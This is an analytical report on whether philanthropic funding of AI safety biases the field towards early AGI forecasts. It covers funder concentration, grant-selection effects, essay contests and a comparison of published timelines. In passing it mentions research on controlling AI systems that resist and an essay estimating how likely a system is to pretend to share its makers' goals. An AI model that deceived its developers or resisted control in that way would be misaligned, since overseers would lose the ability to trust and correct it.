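| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient's share is about 72% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. Manifund counted $409 million from Coefficient in 2025, adding $324 million from its fund for AI to $85 million from a broader fund for catastrophic risks. Coefficient itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. Using that figure would lower its 2025 share only slightly, to 69%.

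Manifund describes the $1 billion for 2026 as an allocation to catastrophic risks as a whole, but Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety alone and counts more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, also expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Manifund's number therefore looks about right, or slightly low, as an estimate for AI alone.

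Coefficient's public database gives a far smaller total. It lists only about $287 million from the two funds for 2026 so far, although Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. The missing grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they resist.

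Several other 2026 figures are quite uncertain. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, gave a target of $200 million on a hiring page that it has since removed. In a summer version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Manifund had expected about $350 million from Longview, a figure it reached by doubling a half-year rise in Longview's running total. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients, and the $250 million in the table is Manifund's estimate.

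Funders can also badly misjudge how much they will give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, then recommended $63 million in the main round alone.

### What the money pays for

Grant records allow only a rough breakdown by use, because many grants support an organisation's general work, and one organisation may do research, train newcomers and advise legislators.

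Technical research is the largest use of the money that the records show clearly. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 38% of the $409 million in Manifund's table. The Resolution and Redwood grants suggest that the amount will be much larger in 2026.

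Training also receives a lot of money, but there is no comparable total. In 2019, Coefficient made its first grant, of $250,000, to what became MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. The first group had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups of about 100 people each per year, and reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security.

Policy grants are harder to add up, because they go to think tanks, university centres and fellowships as well as campaign groups. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts donors' spending on persuading elite institutions to take existential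 risk seriously at hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade. That estimate covers more than persuasion, since the same spending also trained people who went to work in laboratories and government.

Forecasting receives much less. The biggest recent grant in this area is $68 million over three years from Coefficient to Epoch AI, which publishes data on how fast AI is improving. That is about $23 million a year, or roughly 2% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. Epoch also runs benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do) and studies the economics of AI, so only part of this money could pay for predictions of when AGI will arrive. Some grants fund these predictions more directly. For example, the FTX Future Fund gave AI Impacts $250,000 for a survey that asked when AI would exceed human performance.

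Grants for media are also a small part of the total. Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, two animation channels on YouTube, according to Weiss-Blatt's endnotes. Together these grants are about 1.5% of the $780 million she attributes to the foundation. The share may be rising, because The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a shift towards paying video creators. The Future of Life Institute now has a programme to fund people who make videos and other content about AI safety.

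If Coefficient spent as much on videos every year as it gave those two channels in total, that spending and Epoch's grant would together come to about $35 million a year, between 3% and 4% of its expected AI commitments. The true share for forecasting and media could be higher. Berger's letter, for example, cites measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, as evidence of how fast AI is advancing, and a forecaster could do the same. Still, most of the money clearly goes to other work.

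The small share is weaker evidence against the accusation than it looks. A forecast costs far less than a research laboratory, and a $250,000 survey could influence public debate more than a $25 million training grant. A researcher whose grant is for studying AI control, not forecasting, can still tell a journalist when she expects AGI. If grants for technical work favour people who expect AGI soon, far more than 4% of the money could affect what the field says about when AGI will arrive.

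### How far one funder dominates

The three largest funders supplied about 89% of the 2025 total, and Manifund's estimates imply about 78% for 2026. Economists sometimes describe concentration as the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same level of concentration. To calculate it, they square each funder's share of the total, add the squares and divide one by the result, so two funders with half each give a value of two. Manifund's table has thirteen rows, but its figures give 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.

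Manifund leaves out some money, but probably not enough to bring Coefficient's 2025 share below half. That would require another $250 million from the other funders, and Astralis, which has no 2025 figure in the table, raised and spent only a little over $30 million in its first 18 months. Manifund also largely leaves out government money and AI companies' spending on their own safety research, so a broader definition of the field's funding would give Coefficient a smaller share.

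Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. The $168 million that Coefficient reports for 2024 would be only 22% to 37% of that total. The two numbers may not be comparable, since the $168 million might exclude policy grants and Coefficient did not list the funders behind its wider estimate. The article also describes Coefficient's and Good Ventures' share of AI safety philanthropy as "concentrated".

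Coefficient's share also differs from Moskovitz and Tuna's. In 2025 the organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. If its AI grants had the same mix, the couple supplied about 58% of Manifund's 2025 total rather than 72%. But Moskovitz also gives through other channels. He is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and about $5 million of the first round at Lightcone Commons, a new grant process with a similar design. Two of the apparent alternatives to Coefficient therefore depend partly on him.

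A grantee can depend on one funder even when it names several. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters who made commitments in 2025. Coefficient's three-year grant was $28.7 million, so it probably accounts for most of the money. Many of Coefficient's grantees want less than half of their funds to come from any single source, and Coefficient has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to help them achieve this. It thinks reliance on one funder is most serious in policy work, where a group's influence partly depends on who funds it.

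Much of the fall in Coefficient's share between 2025 and 2026 is due to the OpenAI Foundation. Without the foundation's estimated $250 million, Coefficient would have about 62% of the 2026 total instead of 54%. Coefficient's own giving is also expected to grow by nearly $600 million, which is almost four times what all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025. An organisation that relied on Coefficient last year may have more donors to approach this year, but Coefficient will also have much more money to give.

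New donors could add to these totals. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers* (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, estimates that well over $100 billion in pledged shares could become available to philanthropy when OpenAI and Anthropic go public. If 1% of $100 billion went to AI safety each year, that would match Coefficient's expected AI spending for 2026. Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions on AI safety and governance over the next several years.

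He also explains why adding donors may not add as many independent decisions. Most of the new money depends on very few advisers who can find and check projects. Coefficient already advises dozens of other AI safety donors, so a new donor's grant may reflect the same judgement as one from Good Ventures. By contrast, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gets its money from a few donors, but many people help choose its grants. Twelve part-time recommenders evaluated applications in 2026, and around 40 other people can each approve faster grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000.

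The first link therefore holds for philanthropic grants in 2025, unless Manifund has missed a lot of money. It is weaker for 2026, when one funder may supply little more than half of the total. Whether it weakens further depends largely on whether the new donors hire their own advisers or rely on Coefficient's.

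## How grants and hiring could favour people who expect AGI soon

Manifund reports that the 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams usually look for grantees themselves instead of waiting for applications. Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grantees this way too. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety money. Going by Manifund's estimates, these five funders will give about 89% of the field's funding in 2026. Most of the money therefore goes to people a grant-maker already knew about or went looking for.

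Small advantages for people who expect AGI soon could then add up as people choose what to work on, funders compare projects, organisations train and hire, and some people leave.

### Who comes to a funder's attention

Someone who expects AGI in fifty years has less reason to spend her time on forums about it. A grant-maker who finds people through those forums would probably never hear of her, and she would not appear in any count of rejected applicants.

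Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also affect who seeks grants and jobs in the first place. Staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled amateurs, write in *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that AI timelines play a huge role in individual career decisions. The institute has an interest in saying so, since it produces such forecasts, but the claim is plausible because fewer people would leave a good job to prepare for AGI if they expected to retire before it arrived.

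Coefficient does have some open calls, including one for training programmes, events, local groups and media. Another, Project Tailwind, began in September 2026 and looks for founders of new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically filters out Tailwind submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. None of the conditions Manifund lists for these calls mentions a date for AGI, so a founder who expects it in 2060 could apply, but might struggle to explain why the organisation has to start this year.

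The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives unusual applicants a better chance. A small early grant from any of its roughly 40 "Speculators" guarantees a place in the next main round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. An applicant therefore has to convince only one Speculator, which is easier than convincing a committee, although the Speculators were themselves selected. The fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons include Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, both of whom have written about the dangers of AI for many years. This shows that the evaluators come largely from within the field, but not when each of them expects AGI.

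### How urgency enters the decision

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. AGI timelines affect all three judgements. If AGI is five years away, AI risk looks more important to people alive now, and more neglected because few people have time to work on it before then. It may also look less tractable, since a new line of research could take ten years to produce anything useful. A short timeline therefore helps proposals for quick work and can hurt proposals for slow work.

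Some funders openly look for quick work. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists to fill time-sensitive gaps. Jaan Tallinn's priorities at the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, off-switches, and committees with a veto. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could support all of these, but would be less likely to set aside other work for them than someone who expects it soon.

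The most direct evidence that a funder's beliefs affect its grants comes from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it ran an essay contest on when very powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft (2023) wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the organisation wanted challenges to "the worldview that informs our AI-related grantmaking". A funder needs some such view to judge which projects are worth more than others. For the accusation to hold, people who share the view must also get money ahead of equally good applicants who do not.

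From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a funder prefers applicants who expect AGI soon or is only hedging against that possibility. Suppose a funder puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 30% and pays for projects that would help in that case. The people keenest to do that work will often be those who put the chance at 80%, so the funder would end up with grantees who expect AGI much sooner than it does.

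Funders sometimes judge what people say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because it found the researcher's public statements contrary to its values. Manifund's account does not connect the withdrawal with AGI timelines. The organisation that runs the fund's grant process also says it does not want to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI, which would count against some of the strongest warnings about AI. Still, a grantee who saw the withdrawal might become more careful about disagreeing with a funder on any subject.

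### Joining the field and leaving it

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study of how people join this community. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed explains that they began the study in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was reaching the field, because she wanted to see what it would do to a group she already thought of as tight-knit. The researchers analysed the community's "epistemic culture", roughly its habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe, through its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

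They argue that recruiting people and producing claims about AI reinforce each other. Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. She then takes a job building language models, hoping to reduce the risks, and reads forum posts in her spare time about how to reduce them. At each step she learns what to believe from people who took the same route. If most of them expect AGI soon, she will hear that view far more often than the alternatives, and she will hear it from people she likes, who may also help her find work.

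Forums can speed this up. Ahmed told Overthink that people post research without peer review and that others quickly build on it because the questions feel so urgent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers building an intellectual world outside academia, and suggests that they may have left behind some of academia's strengths as well as its problems. Limited evidence suggests that checks by outsiders are rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. The study was a small pilot in which one person did all the coding, and the papers were about making AI safe, not about when AGI will arrive.

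Ahmed and colleagues argue that forecasting and prizes also help build the community. A published forecast gives an estimate but can also persuade a reader to change careers, and a prize can draw someone into the field's debates while producing a good argument. Showing that a forecast recruits people therefore does not show that it is wrong.

Some of what Ahmed says in interviews suggests that funding did not strictly depend on belief. She told Hendrix that computer science professors used money from the FTX Future Fund to get out of teaching for a semester and thought of it as an ordinary grant. She worried that they had not looked into the donor's ideology, but her account also means that the fund gave money to people who had not adopted that ideology. Most of the people she has interviewed struck her as earnest. Some did not consider themselves effective altruists, and several just liked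 the company.

The study is limited evidence for the accusation. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and largely left aside parallel ones, such as AI ethics, so their study can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Other fields, such as climate science, also have career advice, prizes and favourite books. Contributors to the journal's special issue reviewed one another's papers because they had found work critical of the AI world hard to publish elsewhere, so the paper's reviewers probably shared some of its assumptions. The researchers examined how the community develops and maintains itself, but to test the selection effect they would have had to compare members' AGI timelines with those of people who stayed away.

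One essay in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* compares parts of AI safety to a "cutthroat tournament" for grants, jobs, fellowships and even rooms in shared houses. The writer thinks short timelines work more as psychological pressure than as an argument, since people can abandon almost any principle when there seems to be no time left. This is one insider's impression, but if it is right, people who don't feel the pressure may find the work less rewarding and decide the competition isn't worth it.

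The balance of views in the field could shift slowly, without any action by funders, if people with one view leave at a higher rate than people with another. Suppose an organisation starts with equal numbers of people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it later. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second leave each year, and nobody replaces them, those who expect AGI soon will be 64% of the staff after five years. These rates are invented, and the true difference could go the other way. For example, someone who expects AGI in three years might leave a nonprofit for an AI company because she thinks she can do more there.

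The known cases are too few to settle the question. Émile Torres, Gebru's co-author, told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movement, much of it on AI safety, before turning to AI ethics. A survey of AI safety researchers today would miss Torres and everyone else who stopped believing and left.

### When one voice stands for many

Even if every forecaster is honest, listeners can misjudge how much a forecast tells them. Suppose a forecaster says "AGI soon" 80% of the time if AGI is near and 20% of the time if it is not. Dividing 80 by 20 gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which measures how strongly the forecast supports "near" over "not near". If a listener initially gives AGI soon a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplying those odds by 4 makes them even, so her estimate rises to 50%.

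Now suppose a funder pays five such forecasters, who work independently, and publicises one who says "soon", if any do. The reader sees the same forecast from somebody just as honest and skilled. But if AGI is not near, the chance that none of the five says "soon" is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The funder will therefore have a "soon" forecast to publicise about 67% of the time even when AGI is far off, and almost 100% of the time when it is near. The ratio of these two probabilities falls to about 1.5, so the reader's estimate should rise only to about 27%.

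Nobody has lied, yet a reader who knows nothing about the other four forecasters will end up at 50%. The forecast is still weak evidence that AGI is near. It becomes weaker when there are more forecasters to choose from, but it never becomes evidence that AGI is far away. Learning that the other four disagreed would be evidence of that.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | A 20% estimate becomes |
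|---|---|---|
| The only forecaster says "soon" | 4 | 50% |
| At least one of five says "soon" | about 1.5 | 27% |
| At least one of twenty says "soon" | about 1.01 | 20% |
| Exactly one of five says "soon" | 1/64 | 0.4% |
| All five say "soon" | 1,024 | 99.6% |

The large numbers in the bottom row depend on the forecasters being independent, but real forecasters talk to each other. aog, in *aog's Shortform*, finds views on AGI "suspiciously correlated" and suspects that many people pick them up from friends and popular writing instead of working them out. If four of the five forecasters copied the other one, their agreement would give a ratio of 4, the same as a single forecast. A reader who counted five independent opinions would be almost certain when she should be at 50%. Copying would also make the funder's choice harmless, because there would be no dissenting forecaster to leave out.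 aog adds that this happens with other topics too, and that good new ideas often need a group of people to develop them together.

Hiring can weaken the evidence further. If a funder hires only people who will say "soon" whatever they find, the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing from them. The actual field is probably between this and a random sample of competent forecasters. The example also assumes that the reader hears only what the funder publicises, but the public also hears from AI companies, academics and sceptics. The arithmetic does not measure how early funded groups' dates really are.

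Some evidence also suggests that the field disagrees more than it appears to. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts in the field a standard set of questions, including whether AI will ever do roughly all economically valuable thinking more cheaply than people. Their answers were more divided than an outsider might have guessed. If the public hears from only a few alarmed members of such a group, much of the apparent consensus comes from publicity, and grants may have contributed less to it.

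### Paying for disagreement

Two of the field's main funders have offered money to people who could show that the funders were wrong. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced a competition with prizes for arguments that moved its AGI estimates in either direction. Open Philanthropy (2022) welcomed this as a challenge to the fund's most basic assumptions. A funder that only wanted to hear that AGI was coming soon would have had no reason to pay for arguments that it would come later.

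The fund closed when FTX collapsed that November, so we will never know whether a good argument for a later AGI date would have changed its grants.

Open Philanthropy then ran its own contest, with $225,000 in prizes. At the launch, Open Philanthropy (2023) called the prizes "much smaller" than the Future Fund's and hoped people would publish work they had started for the earlier competition. It received 135 entries and chose six winners. One of the two top prizes of $50,000 went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years. They reasoned that people who thought AGI would soon make them rich, or kill them, would save less, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. Rates were not high enough to suggest that investors expected either outcome.

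Judging by their titles, the other five winners wrote mainly about danger. Quintin Pope argued that evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly improve but its good behaviour doesn't keep pace. David Wheaton put the chance that a system would by default pretend to share its makers' goals below 1%. Michael Cohen argued that training AI to imitate people is probably safe. The contest is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy would reward people who thought it was too worried about danger. It is weaker evidence about AGI timelines, because only one winning entry was mainly about them.

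The EA Forum's page of posts connected with the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* includes an essay called "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely". The essay directly rejects short timelines, and it did not win. But well over 100 other entries also lost, and the judges may have thought its argument weak. Winning did not mean that an essay had changed anyone's mind. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not agree with everything in the winning entries, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different ones.

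Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Here too, the disagreement was about danger. The tournament's experts gave a median 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 0.38%.

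Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants to the institute, worth $6.3 million over three years, in December 2022. This was shortly after the tournament ended and before the prize, so the prize cannot have caused the grants. The grants show that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund years of work by people who might keep producing answers it disliked. The Future Fund did something similar on a smaller scale when it paid for the AI Impacts survey. A funder can choose who runs a survey but has much less control over the answers.

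It is unclear whether any of this changed later grants. Schukraft's announcement doesn't include estimates from before and after the contest, or list any grant that Open Philanthropy made or refused because of an entry. The organisation's reported commitments to AI safety roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but this does not necessarily mean it ignored the sceptics it had rewarded. AI also improved quickly in those years, which could have offset the sceptics' effect on its estimates, and a donor may reasonably spend more on a small risk if the harm would be enormous.

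A large safety research grant to someone who publicly expects AGI after 2050, on the same terms as everyone else, would be a stronger sign of openness than a contest. A contest pays a sceptic once for disagreeing, while a grant would let her hire people, train students and talk to journalists as a member of the field.

### The missing applicants

Funders publish many of the grants they make, but not when the applicants they rejected expect AGI. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Even if all eight expected AGI by 2030, we could not tell whether the fund preferred such people without knowing what the rejected applicants expected. If they all expected AGI by 2030 too, the grants would be no evidence of a preference, but if half expected it after 2050, the grants would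 suggest one.

A fair comparison would need some measure of how good applicants' proposals were, as well as the dates by which they expected AGI. For the funders that give most of the money, there may be no list of rejected applicants. The comparison would then need a record of everyone their staff considered approaching, which would still leave out people the staff had never heard of.

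## Whether funded forecasts are earlier or less accurate than others

Outsiders cannot see which applicants funders rejected, but they can read the forecasts that funded groups publish. If funding makes forecasts earlier, funded groups should expect AGI sooner than other people do, and AI should improve more slowly than they predicted. One prominent group predicted too much progress for 2025. Another has received millions of dollars from the field's largest funder, yet its AGI dates are among the most distant published. On several tests, AI has improved faster than its panels expected.

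### Who expects AGI when

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the best-known early dates for AGI. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes far more capable than people, all during 2027. According to its website, the nonprofit gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large, unnamed individual donor. Manifund's *AI Futures Project* page lists $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors in 2025.

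The team's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. By the summer of 2025 its members' medians ran from about 2028 to 2033, according to a reply one of them wrote to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, an outside assessment. (A median is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.) Their medians moved later over the rest of that year and then earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming.

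By November the team expected much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown in development, so someone who expects one could agree with the team about the technology and still forecast a later year.

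The Forecasting Research Institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee, reports much later dates. It regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. The panel's principal investigator, Ezra Karger, is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), so he at least has a career outside AI safety. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

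Those years make the panel look more confident of AGI than it is, because they assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it does happen, the experts put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance would not pass 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they treat the medians of separate questions as one person's answers.

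The survey question may also make the forecasts later. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute for asking panellists to predict what the panel will say instead of what will be true. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 might answer 2050 because she thinks her colleagues will take five years to acknowledge that it has arrived.

The best-known source of forecasts from people who mostly have no tie to AI safety donors is a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Its 2,778 respondents, who had all published at leading conferences, gave a median of 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, had medians of August 2028 and October 2032 for two different definitions of general AI.

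People at the companies give early dates too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI will build its own successor without human help at roughly 60% by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in May 2026. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | When | Who pays |
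|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its programmers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Survival and Flourishing Fund, an unnamed donor |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90% of professionals in every desk job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Grants, including Open Philanthropy's |
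| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | Philanthropic grants |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI that passes a fixed list of tests | 2028 (easier list), 2032 (harder list) | Various, including Open Philanthropy grants |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor unaided | About 60% by end of 2028 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | OpenAI |

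The comparison supports part of the accusation. Kokotajlo's group expects AGI about twenty years earlier than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and it is funded by the kind of donors the accusers have in mind. But company leaders, who don't need grants and have their own commercial motives, give dates similar to the group's. Philanthropists also paid to collect and publish the surveyed researchers' later dates.

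A critic could fairly reply that the institute's late dates come from its panellists, not its staff. The institute was already reporting late dates before Open Philanthropy's grants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that experts in the institute's 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 45.5% chance that he would do so by 2050. Superforecasters gave 1% and 20.5%. In 2026, after more than three years of the grants, the experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. Fifteen or fewer experts answered the 2022 question, and the 2026 question was worded differently, so a small change between the two means little, but the results give no sign that the money pulled the experts' dates forward.

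### How far definitions explain the gaps

On Metaculus, the choice of definition moves the date by about four years. In the AI Impacts survey, it moved the date by 69 years. Researchers asked about machines able to carry out every *task* gave a median of 2047, while others asked about every *occupation* gave a median of 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and answered from their first impression of the question.

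Different definitions, however, probably don't explain the twenty-year gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute, because their definitions are about equally demanding. The institute's panel had to imagine a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. (A footnote on the same page gives a higher standard, the top human performance on most such tasks.) The AI Futures Project asks for an AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all mental work. If anything, its standard of skill is higher, although it sets no limit on cost.

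A more likely cause is the feedback loop that Kokotajlo's team expects once AI can do AI research, in which better AI speeds up the work of producing even better AI. Someone who thinks this loop will be strong can expect only a year or two between an automated coder and AI far beyond human ability. Another person could agree with the team about everything AI can do today but expect a much longer wait, because they think experiments, chips or data will hold the loop back.

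Open Philanthropy itself once published a late forecast. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked there, used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it. Her median was around 2050. In a retrospective that a reader quotes under a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that she was close on spending and the price of computing but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes a given chip about 3.7 times as useful and the second about 240 times.

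Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he has an interest in showing that late forecasts were wrong. But Cotra's error is hard to reconcile with the accusation. She was uncertain about algorithms and rounded her estimate down. Rounding up would have better served a funder that wanted early dates, consciously or not.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusual among early forecasts because it contains many numbers that anyone can check. The first full check, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), is a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project. It compares how far each quantity moved with how far it was predicted to move. A score of 100% means that the quantity moved as fast as predicted, and 50% means that it moved half as fast.

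They estimated that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, so what takes a year in the scenario would take about eighteen months. One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation took about four months longer than predicted to reach $500 billion.

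The forecasters averaged their scores by category so that computing power, where the scenario did well, would not dominate. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, and counting every prediction equally would have raised the average to 75%. Their method was fairly harsh, and they would have chosen equal weighting if they had wanted to flatter their own record.

They probably graded the scenario's descriptions more generously than its numbers. They judged most of the descriptions to be on pace, including a prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, which many outcomes would have satisfied. One reader gave the prediction of a "frequently" updated model a B or B-minus, objecting that the authors had never said how often it would be updated.

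The score later rose to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and Kokotajlo now works with about 75%. Some of the improvement may come from a change in questions, because the AI Futures Project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and some older predictions about computing power. The team also conceded that, contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and that the team's biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

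*AI 2027* did exaggerate the speed of progress in 2025, but by much less than it would have to for the accusation to hold. Progress at 65% of the predicted speed moves the scenario's last stage from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029, or to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after the team allows for slower growth in computing power and staff. The team also regarded the scenario as faster than its central forecasts. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a similar milestone was 2030, so judging him by the scenario alone means using a timeline he thought was probably too short.

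### Forecasters who were too slow

Many of the mistakes by funded forecasters were underestimates of how fast AI would progress. If the funding mainly rewarded exaggeration, most should have been overestimates. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

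Something similar happened more quickly in spring 2026, when the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute itself judges that its median expert has been underestimating progress on benchmarks.

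People who work inside AI safety made the same mistake. A researcher at Redwood Research, another of Coefficient Giving's grantees, had expected AI to improve a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. He reversed that view in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* after seeing what new systems could do with large programming jobs. A grantee who needed to sound alarmed would have had no reason to predict a slower year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster scored his January predictions and found that his estimate of the task length AI could handle already looked too low by early March.

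Forecasters erred in both directions. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, asked people to predict the year's results. They expected the best system to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by December, and it scored 81%. But their forecast of the leading AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, found that respondents who expected very advanced AI before 2030 also predicted higher benchmark scores, which would have made them less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

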